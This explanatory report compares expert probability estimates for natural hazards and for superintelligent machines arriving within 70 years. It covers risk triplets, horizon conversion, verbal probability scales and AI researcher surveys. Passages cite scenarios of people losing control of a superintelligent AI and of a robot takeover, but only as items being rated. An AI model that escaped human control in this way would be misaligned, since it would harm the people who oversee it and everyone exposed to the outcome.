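# Expert estimates of the chance of superintelligent machines within 70 years, and how they compare with estimates for natural hazards

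## Chance words and danger scores in lists of threats

A threat rating pairs an estimate of how likely a disaster is with an estimate of how much damage it would do. Scientists, forecasters and journalists publish such ratings for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war, and some include superintelligent machines in the same list. Raters may express the likelihood as odds, a percentage or a verbal probability, which is a word or phrase for a chance, such as "high" or "unlikely". They often express the damage as a danger score, usually a number from 1 to 10.

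Suppose a list contains this entry: "Superintelligent machines. Chance within 70 years: high. Danger score: 8." A reader needs to know which event the rater had in mind, by when it would have to happen, how likely the rater thought it was, and how bad it would be. Only the time limit is clear. The entry's horizon, the period within which the event must happen for the estimate to count as right, is 70 years, so an entry written in 2026 runs to 2096. Different readers attach different numbers to "high". An 8 is worse than a 7, but nobody knows by how much, so multiplying the score by the chance makes no sense. The event is also unclear, because the rater may have meant that someone will build a superintelligent machine or that such a machine will cause a catastrophe.

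Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a format that makes these gaps easy to see. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each set of answers forms a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole collection:

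R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They disliked the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates an unlikely disaster with a likely nuisance. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence.

A magazine entry with one chance and one score contains only one triplet. That is tolerable for a ten-kilometre asteroid, because the impact and the damage happen together, but it is a poor fit for superintelligence.

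### What counts as superintelligence, and what counts as harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect far cleverer than the most gifted people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. A chess program doesn't qualify because it is good at only one thing. A company doesn't qualify either, in Bostrom's view, because although it can do things that no single person can, it isn't an intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, distinguished for Microsoft between artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence, which goes far beyond it. A signatory of the October 2025 public statement against superintelligence research, writing in Asia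 Times, defined it in nearly the same way, as systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

In the United States, the phrase has recently acquired a second, official meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds only federal agencies and leaves the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*; the president's science and technology adviser has 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. An American agency that writes "super intelligence" may therefore mean an ordinary chatbot. This report uses the word in Bostrom's sense.

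Building such a machine is one event, and suffering a catastrophe because of it is another. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, describe the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction in two steps: developers create AGI with superhuman planning ability, and then people lose control of it. The second step has a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For catastrophes that come about in this way,

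P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival).

A hypothetical rater thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving within 70 years and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives, which makes the chance of catastrophe 3%. If the rater writes "high" with the 60% in mind and "8" with the catastrophe in mind, both ratings are honest, but a reader who combines them will conclude that there is a high chance of disaster, which the rater does not believe.

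### Counting and judging

Chances also differ in what they are based on. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a number that expresses a state of knowledge. To give "probability" an exact meaning, they used a lottery basket containing 1,000 numbered coupons. If the coupons are mixed and someone draws one, her confidence that it will be number 632 or lower is called "probability 0.632". She can use the same number to express her confidence about a horse race, or about a war that will happen once or not at all, and other people will know what she means.

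Asteroid estimates rely heavily on counting past impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events to count, nor a theory from which to deduce a probability. They think the remaining option, the forecaster's judgement, is too weak a basis for public policy.

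Others draw a milder conclusion from the same facts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The numbers used in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative assessments, but there is nothing better to work with when "doing nothing" is itself one of the choices. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing in part that stated probabilities let others track who forecasts AI progress well.

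The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI differs from other events in degree and not in kind, and neither side claims that estimates for superintelligence come from counting past cases. They disagree about how much decision-makers may rely on a number that comes from judgment. If a list gave a 1% chance for both an asteroid and a superintelligent machine, the two figures would rest on very different amounts of evidence.

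### Three lists from 2010

Between June and October 2010, two American science magazines published three lists of possible catastrophes and upheavals. One rated intelligent machines "likely", one called a robot takeover "indeterminate", and one left machines out.

Scientific American's *12 Events That Will Change Everything* came first, in June, and rated in words how likely each event was to happen by 2050. It called machine self-awareness, human cloning and polar meltdown "likely", a deadly pandemic "50-50", and a nuclear exchange and an asteroid collision "unlikely". The magazine's editors set these ratings, according to The Week's *The last word*, an authorised reprint of six of the entries. Larry Greenemeier, the journalist who wrote the machine entry, quoted several experts, but none gave a probability or a date. Will Wright, the designer of the Sims games, came closest, saying that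 machines could become self-aware in our lifetime.

Those experts disagreed about harm. Wright said that once people shared the planet with some form of superintelligence, the outcome would be unpredictable. The logician Selmer Bringsjord thought that people could keep control through careful programming and responsible use, and worried mainly about someone secretly putting enhanced machine intelligence into a weapon. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to evolve beyond human control or even understanding, though not in the manner of an alien invasion. The list's rating of "likely" referred only to whether superintelligent machines would arrive, and the list had no danger score.

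The editors rated the chance of a self-aware machine, not of superintelligence. Bostrom's definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious, so one could exist without self-awareness, and a self-aware machine might not be very intelligent. Greenemeier's entry links the two through a process Wright described, in which a self-aware machine improves itself and each generation builds a better one, perhaps within hours. Each later step needs its own probability, which the editors didn't give.

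The economist Robin Hanson, in *Yawn, World Remade*, took "likely" to mean more than 50% and was astonished that the magazine had given such a forecast only a 700-word comment. He argued that the forecast, if believed, had greater consequences than the other eleven events combined. He concluded that the editors either didn't believe their own estimate, didn't understand what would follow from it, or, like their readers, found changes several decades away uninteresting. His reading of "likely" is sound, since the same scale includes "50-50" and "likely" must rank above it. His conclusion about the stakes needs more support, because it relies on the unrated links in Wright's chain.

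The asteroid entry in the same list has a different fault, because its single rating covers objects of very different sizes. A 25-metre object explodes in the atmosphere about every 200 years, a 140-metre object strikes about every 30,000 years, and a one-kilometre object about every 700,000 years. Over the 40 years to 2050, those frequencies give chances of roughly 18%, 0.13% and 0.006%. All three are "unlikely", but the largest is some 3,000 times the smallest, so the rating conveys little unless the entry specifies a size.

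Corey Powell, the editor in chief of *Discover*, set his own odds in *30 Ways the World Could End* (Powell, 2010), which revisited a list of 20 disasters he had drawn up a decade earlier and added ten. He rated a robot takeover "indeterminate", his class for events that have never happened or that depend on mechanisms beyond present science, and remarked that the technology had made only modest progress since 2000. The same class includes divine intervention and the possibility that the world is a dream. He rated the merger of human and machine intelligence, which Kurzweil dated to 2045, "indeterminate, but likely" because, he said, it had already started.

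Kaplan and Garrick's distinction between frequency and probability resolves the apparent contradiction in Powell's "indeterminate, but likely". No frequency exists, but Powell judges the chance to be above even. Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to "indeterminate" alone, because they held that a shortage of data is exactly when one has to use probability. Powell gave a robot takeover only that word, so a reader can't tell whether he thought its chance was one in three or one in a billion. He also set no common deadline for the threats, so "likely" could mean this century or a later one.

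Powell handled an uprising in a space colony better, because he rated the chance of the event separately from the chance of harm. He gave high odds that a colony would break away politically and low odds that the break would be catastrophic. He could have rated superintelligent machines the same way.

The remaining list, Scientific American's *Laying Odds on the Apocalypse* (September 2010), looks the most exact. In it, John Matson and John Pavlus gave each of eight threats odds over a stated period and a "destruction ranking" from 1 (localised chaos) to 10 (the end of the universe). AI is not among the eight, although the same magazine had rated self-aware machines "likely" three months earlier. Kaplan and Garrick proposed covering such omissions with a category called "other", which would hold every scenario the analyst has not thought of and have its own probability, but Matson and Pavlus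 did not include one.

They based both the odds and the destruction rankings on researchers' opinions, and described the odds as "informed conjecture". It is hard to see how they got from the opinions to the odds. Joseph Fair, the expert in the pandemic entry, declined to predict when a pandemic might strike and instead scored civilisation's preparedness at two out of ten. The entry still gives odds of one in two in the next 30 years. Five of the eight entries quote a named expert, but only one of those experts, Kennette Benedict of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gave a probability. She put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on a city within 15 years at better than even, whereas the odds in her entry's heading, one in 30 over ten years, are for nuclear war.

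### Bringing the odds to 70 years

The periods in that list run from ten years to a trillion, which makes the printed odds useless for comparison. To convert them, assume that the event has the same chance r in every year, whatever happened in the years before. This r is the annual rate. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself T times. If the published chance over T years is p, then

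(1 − r)^T = 1 − p, so 1 − r = (1 − p)^(1/T).

Raising this to the 70th power gives the chance of 70 quiet years, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one event:

P(70 years) = 1 − (1 − p)^(70/T).

For the pandemic, p is 1/2 and T is 30, so the exponent is about 2.33. One half to that power is about 0.20, and subtracting this from 1 gives a 70-year chance of about 80%. Scaling the chance in proportion to time would give 117%, which is impossible. The two methods nearly agree when the chance is small, so one in 100 over 1,000 years becomes 0.07% over 70 years by either method.

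The table applies the formula to the odds and rankings of Scientific American.

| Threat | Published odds | Chance within 70 years at a constant rate | Destruction ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer pandemic | 1 in 2 in 30 years | about 80% | 4 |
| Runaway global warming | 1 in 2 in 200 years | about 22% | 3 |
| Solar superstorm | 1 in 20 in 15 years | about 21% | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 30 in 10 years | about 21% | 6 |
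| Supervolcano | 1 in 100 in 1,000 years | 0.07% | 5 |
| Giant asteroid (10 km) | 1 in 1 million in 100 years | 0.00007% | 9 |
| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 1 in 15 in 100 million years | about 0.000005% | 7 |
| Bubble nucleation | 1 in 1 billion in 1 trillion years | about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ % | 10 |

The printed odds cover different periods, so ranking the threats by those odds gives a badly wrong order. Over 70 years, the odds of one in 2 for warming, one in 20 for a solar superstorm and one in 30 for nuclear war all convert to nearly the same chance, about 21%. The printed odds of a gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from a dying star, are one in 15, which is higher than the odds for nuclear war, but over 70 years they fall to about one in 21 million.

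The figures at the bottom of the table need particular caution because, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable*, a calculated probability is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may not fit the problem, or someone may have made an arithmetic mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated figure, the figure is suspect. One example is bubble nucleation, in which a bubble of space with new laws of nature appears and spreads at nearly the speed of light. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the physics behind the estimate is mistaken, and that in that case the true chance over 70 years is one in a million. This possibility alone contributes one in a billion, more than ten billion times the figure in the table. Alexander Vilenkin, the physicist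 in that entry, offered to bet a large amount of money against the event, which seems a more sensible way to express what he knows.

### When a constant rate is a fair assumption

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the same model in continuous form in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If μ is the constant rate, the chance of the event before time t is 1 − e^(−μt), which agrees with the formula above when μ = −ln(1 − p)/T. For a rate that changes, they replaced μ with its average over the period. So the conversion still works if the rate varies from year to year, as long as its average over the next 70 years equals its average over the period the published odds cover.

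Asteroids come close to meeting that condition. The supply of large rocks near the Earth's orbit hardly changes in a few centuries, nothing people do alters it, and an impact in one year doesn't make another more or less likely in the next. But our knowledge of asteroids can change quickly. One impact by a one-kilometre asteroid every 700,000 years means a chance of one in 7,000 per century. Astronomers have since identified the paths of 95% of the asteroids above that size, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report an estimate of one in 120,000 for the coming century. The estimate is lower because of those observations, and the long-run frequency hasn't changed.

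The risk from warming isn't constant over time. The likelihood of a catastrophic outcome depends partly on how far countries meet their targets for cutting emissions, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note, and partly on how strongly the climate responds. Later decades are more dangerous than earlier ones if emissions continue, because heat accumulates, but the danger may level off if emissions stop. The magazine's expert, the geophysicist Henry Pollack, feared that humanity could set off the irreversible melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets by the end of this century, and called it "touch and go" whether people would avoid losing them. At a constant rate, the printed odds of one in 2 over 200 years imply only about a 27% chance by 2100. That is hard to reconcile with "touch and go", unless the odds refer to a later and worse stage of melting that the entry doesn't define.

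Nuclear war and pandemics fall somewhere between. Their rates change with politics, medicine and travel, so the 21% and 80% figures apply only if the world stays as dangerous as the magazine judged it to be in 2010. Benedict's estimate for nuclear terrorism shows how much that condition can matter. She put the chance at slightly better than even over 15 years, and even odds extended at a constant rate come to 96% over 70 years. Her 15 years ended in September 2025 without such an attack. That doesn't refute her forecast, but it is a reason not to extend the rate unchanged.

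A new technology fits the constant-rate formula worst of all. A constant rate would have made superintelligence as likely to arrive in 1999 as in 2024. In Bostrom's 1998 argument, the chance is close to zero while the hardware is too weak, and it rises as the machines improve. He estimated that the human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹², and processor speed was doubling every 12 to 18 months. On that trend, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He then argued that the software would follow, and concluded that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

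No formula can convert a technology forecast for one date into a forecast for another. Two people in 2010 might both have given superintelligence a 50% chance by 2050. The first, who thinks it is a hard engineering problem that steady work will solve, would say 95% by 2080. The second, who thinks the known methods will either succeed by 2050 or hit a barrier that lasts for centuries, would say 55%. A formula that assumes the same chance every year gives 70% for both, which neither believes, so someone has to ask them about 2080.

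## Turning words such as "high" and "likely" into numbers

Converting a forecast from one time horizon to another requires a numerical probability, so someone must first decide what number a word such as "high" stands for. People who decide this separately choose very different numbers, as the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent discovered in 1951 and recounted nearly fourteen years later in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

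In March 1951, Kent and his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One said about 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

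Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the vocabulary. They began with eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but this drew finer distinctions than their evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and found words for five ranges:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take 10
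- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5

They used "possible" only for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds they could not estimate, and ruled that nobody should put an adjective in front of it. Kent wrote that it is possible for any horse to win a ten-horse race, even one with three legs.

### How researchers find the number

The simplest way to find out what a word such as "likely" means to readers is to ask them. Kent had about two dozen NATO officers put numbers on the words expressing chance in a set of sentences, according to *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018). In a companion article to Kent's, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported a survey that showed general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions.

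A single number doesn't show the range of probabilities a word can cover, so later researchers have often asked people for three numbers: the lowest probability the word could mean, the highest, and a best guess. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, collected such answers from about 800 members of the public and used them to build a scale in two ways. In one, they counted the best guesses and put the border between two neighbouring words at the number people chose equally often for both.

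The other way used membership functions, which give each number a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a word. Suppose a reader thinks "likely" means at least 60%, at most 90%, and most naturally 80%. Her function rises in a straight line from 0 at 60% to 1 at 80% and falls back to 0 at 90%, so 70% scores 0.5. Wintle and colleagues averaged these functions across all readers and set the border between two neighbouring words where their averages crossed.

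Both methods describe how people already use the words. Most organisations instead set an official scale that defines each word. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) observed that these scales differ greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

### What readers do with an official scale

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked volunteers (223 of them, according to Dialogue Earth) to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and assign numbers to the words describing probability. For example, the volunteers read that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. Their numbers differed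 markedly from the panel's, even when they could see the panel's definitions.

Budescu, Por and colleagues then studied the question in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, some 10,000 people took part, and most of them read words for high probabilities as lower than intended and words for low probabilities as higher. On average, 27% of readings matched the IPCC's definitions when readers had to follow a link to see them, which they did about one time in eight, and 40% matched when the percentages were in the sentence.

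Wintle and colleagues ran a similar test with the scale in ICD 203, the directive that sets standards for American intelligence analysis. They gave 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from published intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Readers gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the number the writer meant. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by their combined span. "Very unlikely" officially means 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% overlaps by 10 points out of a combined 19 and scores 53%.

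| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with percentages in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with percentages in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap score is too low for readers who give narrow ranges. Someone who answers 65–70% for "likely", officially 55–80%, has understood the word but scores only 20%. The right-hand column is therefore a fairer measure, but even there about two in five guesses fell outside the official range when readers had only words. The link and the pop-up helped little, largely because fewer than half the readers who had them used them. A key on another page of a magazine would probably help readers just as little.

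A forecast that gives a percentage may not need a word such as "likely" beside it. In an experiment published in 2021, about 1,200 Canadians and Americans looked at NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%, and then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Among those who had seen the scale with its numbers, 40% of best guesses fell in the right range when the forecast contained only the word. When the forecast contained the percentages, 69% did, with or without the word. Among people who read only a word, the median guess was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". More than a third of them answered within one percentage point of 50%, and some may have meant "I don't know".

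### How language models read the same words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models, the systems behind chatbots, to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions of probability, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher numbers. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Few people give 37 as their own answer, because they split between numbers near zero and numbers near 50, which bears out Kent's worry about the word.

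A person who reads "unlikely" in a chatbot's answer will therefore tend to assume a lower chance than the model assigns to the word. Some models also convert between words and numbers inconsistently. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then, in a separate query, asked for the number that matched the word. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

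Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used another way to turn words into numbers. They first compiled the values people give to 115 expressions. In seven of eight tests, these values gave some indication of which of a model's answers were correct, but for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems they did worse than chance. They then fitted new values to each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether its answers were right. Roughly, if a model is right nine times in ten when it writes "probable", the word means about 90% when that model uses it. This is the most meaningful translation because it is based on results. But it needs many answers that someone can mark, and nobody has those for an expert who has called superintelligence "likely" once.

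### Why the same word gets different numbers for different threats

The number readers attach to a word such as "likely" depends on the event it describes as well as on the reader. Averaging over many readers can even out random differences between them, but not the effect of the event, which matters more for a list that includes both asteroids and superintelligent machines.

Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) showed that people read a chance word as a higher number when the event is common. They take "likely" snow to mean a higher chance in December than in October. Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters, who learn fixed percentages for certain phrases, vary as much as anyone else when the context changes. A reader who knows that large asteroids almost never strike will assign a lower number to any chance word used about them. Superintelligence has no past frequency, so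 readers must supply their own comparison. Someone who thinks of the steady improvement of computers will read "likely" as a higher number than someone who thinks of inventions that never came.

In three experiments, Harris and Corner (2011) found that people also took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the outcome was worse. Weber and Hilton (1990) had earlier studied the effects of severity and rarity in medical predictions, where they are hard to separate because the gravest illnesses are often rare. A giant asteroid impact is both very rare and very destructive, so rarity lowers the chance a reader infers while severity raises it, and nobody can say in advance which effect will be larger for a given reader.

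Because of the severity effect, readers of a list with danger scores may count the harm twice. A danger score of 8 makes them read "low" as a higher chance than they would for a harmless event, and they then combine that chance with the score. With superintelligence, the effect also depends on which event the reader has in mind, since the arrival of a machine may sound neutral, unlike a catastrophe. How the same outcome is worded seems to matter less. In the experiment with the displaced civilians, readers gave much the same numbers whether the forecast was that half would survive or that half would die.

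In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's best guesses for "unlikely" varied much more than those for "likely", with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 21 points against 13. In the older studies that Petridis and colleagues used, people's average numbers for the two words add up to 85 rather than 100, so a reader can't safely assume that "unlikely to happen" and "likely not to happen" stand for the same figure.

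### Three official scales side by side

The table shows the IPCC's scale, the American scale in ICD 203, and the British government's "probability yardstick" for intelligence assessments, as it stood in 2019.

| IPCC | United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (yardstick) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: under 1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% |
| Very unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
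| Unlikely: under 33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66%; more likely than not: over 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Likely: over 66% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Very likely: over 90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: over 99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% |

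The three scales also differ in design. The American ranges meet end to end. The British ones have gaps between them, so no term covers a 22% chance, and they assign 40–50% to "realistic possibility", a phrase similar to the one that misled Kent's board. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and a one-in-a-million event is correctly called "unlikely". Wintle and colleagues suspect that this confuses readers, who may think "likely" stops at 90%, where "very likely" begins.

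None of the three scales distinguishes between probabilities below 1%. The American scale stops there, and the other two use a single term for everything from 0 to 1%. By Scientific American's odds, a supervolcano (0.07% over 70 years) is a thousand times as likely as a ten-kilometre asteroid (0.00007%), but both are "exceptionally unlikely" on the IPCC scale and a "remote chance" on the British one.

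More words would not solve this. Giving every tenfold step from 10% down to one in a billion its own word would take eight words for small chances alone. People produce only five or six chance words when asked, and Wintle and colleagues warn that readers may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven. When laypeople had to describe ten different surgical risks in words, most of them small, they couldn't find enough words to distinguish them, a limit that numbers don't have.

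### What "high" and "low" can cover

None of the three scales includes "high" by itself, so a reader who wants to use one to convert "Superintelligent machines. Chance within 70 years: high" into a number must first choose the nearest phrase. If "high" means "highly likely" or "very likely", the chance is 80–90% on the British scale, 80–95% on the American and over 90% on the IPCC's. Kent listed "highly likely" as a synonym for "almost certain", which he put at 87–99%. If "high" means "likely", the ranges are 55–75%, 55–80% and over 66%. Across all these readings, the chance could be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%.

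That wide range changes the estimated chance of catastrophe by less than a factor of two. Suppose again that a superintelligent machine would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived. The overall chance is then 2.75% if "high" means 55%, and just under 5% if it means nearly 100%.

The word "low" is far less precise. A rater could use it for a 5% chance or for a chance of one in a million, which is 50,000 times smaller. Both count as a "remote chance" on the British scale and as "very unlikely" on the IPCC's. If a rater marked twenty independent threats "low", the chance that at least one happens would be 64% if each had a 5% chance, but 0.002% if each had a chance of one in a million.

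Raters may also use "high" to compare the threats on their list, a meaning that no official scale captures. A 5% chance is about 70,000 times the figure for the ten-kilometre asteroid, so a rater who has just assessed asteroids might reasonably call it high, even though 5% is a "remote chance" on the British scale.

The time horizon can also change which word applies. A 1% chance in a single year falls in the lowest American class, "almost no chance". If that annual rate stays constant, the chance over 70 years is about 50%, which is a "roughly even chance" on the same scale. A rater and a reader could therefore both use the scale correctly and still misunderstand each other, if the rater is thinking of a year and the reader of a lifetime.

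### Words or ranges

Kent disparagingly called the colleagues who resisted his chart "poets". They argued that a writer sometimes suspects something is more than barely possible but lacks the evidence to write "probably". A phrase such as "may well" conveys that suspicion without claiming to have measured it. The poets also pointed out that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's precision, which Kent conceded and deplored.

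A modern objection to numbers is that a figure such as 62% looks calculated when it may be only a hunch. That's a good reason not to write "62%" about superintelligence, but it's no reason to prefer "likely" to "between 30% and 90%". The range conveys more doubt than the word does, and shows how much. In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants more often used words for uncertainty that came from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers for uncertainty about how outcomes are distributed. The difference shrank greatly when the words and numbers were equally precise, so much of the appeal of words was their vagueness, which a wide range also offers.

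A range can mislead if the writer doesn't explain what it is for. In "likely (55–80%)", the figures define the word, but a reader could easily mistake them for a measure of how sure the forecaster is of this particular event. Budescu (2016) suggested to the IPCC that authors should be free to narrow the standard range when their evidence allows it, for example by writing "likely (65–75%)", so that the figures also describe the specific forecast.

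Words for probability can also encourage or discourage an action, even when they express the same chance. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effect was "quite uncertain", although a control group gave the two phrases the same probability. Kent noted that a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, but calling it "improbable" makes it sound dismissible. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. An implied recommendation is useful when giving advice, but it is a defect in a table of threats, where one entry may sound more urgent than another with the same probability.

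Rounding a forecast to a word also reduces its accuracy. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss using 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events. It grouped the numbers into classes as coarse as common chance words, including those recommended to American intelligence analysts, and checked the forecasts again against what had happened. Accuracy consistently fell, and not only for extreme or short-range forecasts. On the American scale, for example, 58% and 78% both become "likely", so the forecaster's distinction between them is lost. The results show that the extra detail can carry information, but the questions had known answers, so we can't assume that experts separate 58% from 78% as well when the question is whether a superintelligent machine will arrive by 2096.

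Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in a Canadian intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011, in which analysts wrote a score out of ten beside each phrase about likelihood, such as "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts objected at first, especially to percentages, which they feared would look like scientific measurements. In time they accepted the numbers and paid closer attention to the judgements behind them.

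## Surveying AI researchers on when superintelligence will arrive

Researchers who survey AI experts ask for numbers, which avoids the trouble with words such as "likely". Their results still depend on how they define the event, whom they ask, how they word the question and how they combine the answers. In 2023, for example, two questions that sound almost the same produced dates 69 years apart.

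Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported their answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has since run much larger surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

### Defining the event

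Müller and Bostrom wanted a term that wasn't tied to one school of thought, so they avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level" and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. One expert replied that he couldn't say what a typical person was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", since it could refer to most of the professions that exist or to the professions most people work in.

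AI Impacts also uses the term HLMI in its surveys but defines it more strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider only whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them. A machine that matched an average accountant, teacher and lawyer might meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall far short of this one.

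AI Impacts also asks about the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In every round, respondents have put this much later than HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined forecast from the 2023 survey, which reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation. Yet full automation shouldn't come later than HLMI, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

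| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | Even chance of machines that do every task | Even chance of machines that do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | over 15% | 2061 | more than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the survey.

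Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's manual work, may make full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also not think of physical work until they read the word "occupations", or may, despite the instructions, give the date when they expect employers to actually use the machines.

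The claim that "experts expect human-level AI by 2042" uses the earlier of two available dates, and nobody has shown that the earlier date is the better estimate. Both events also fall short of superintelligence. A machine that did every task slightly better than people would count as HLMI, but it would not greatly outperform the best people, as a superintelligence would.

### Choosing whom to ask

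Müller and Bostrom deliberately chose groups with different outlooks. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many participants doubted claims of easy progress. Another had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose participants want AI research to return to that goal. The other two groups were members of the Greek association for AI and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

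| Group | Replies | Even chance of HLMI by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Existential catastrophe, given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
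| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

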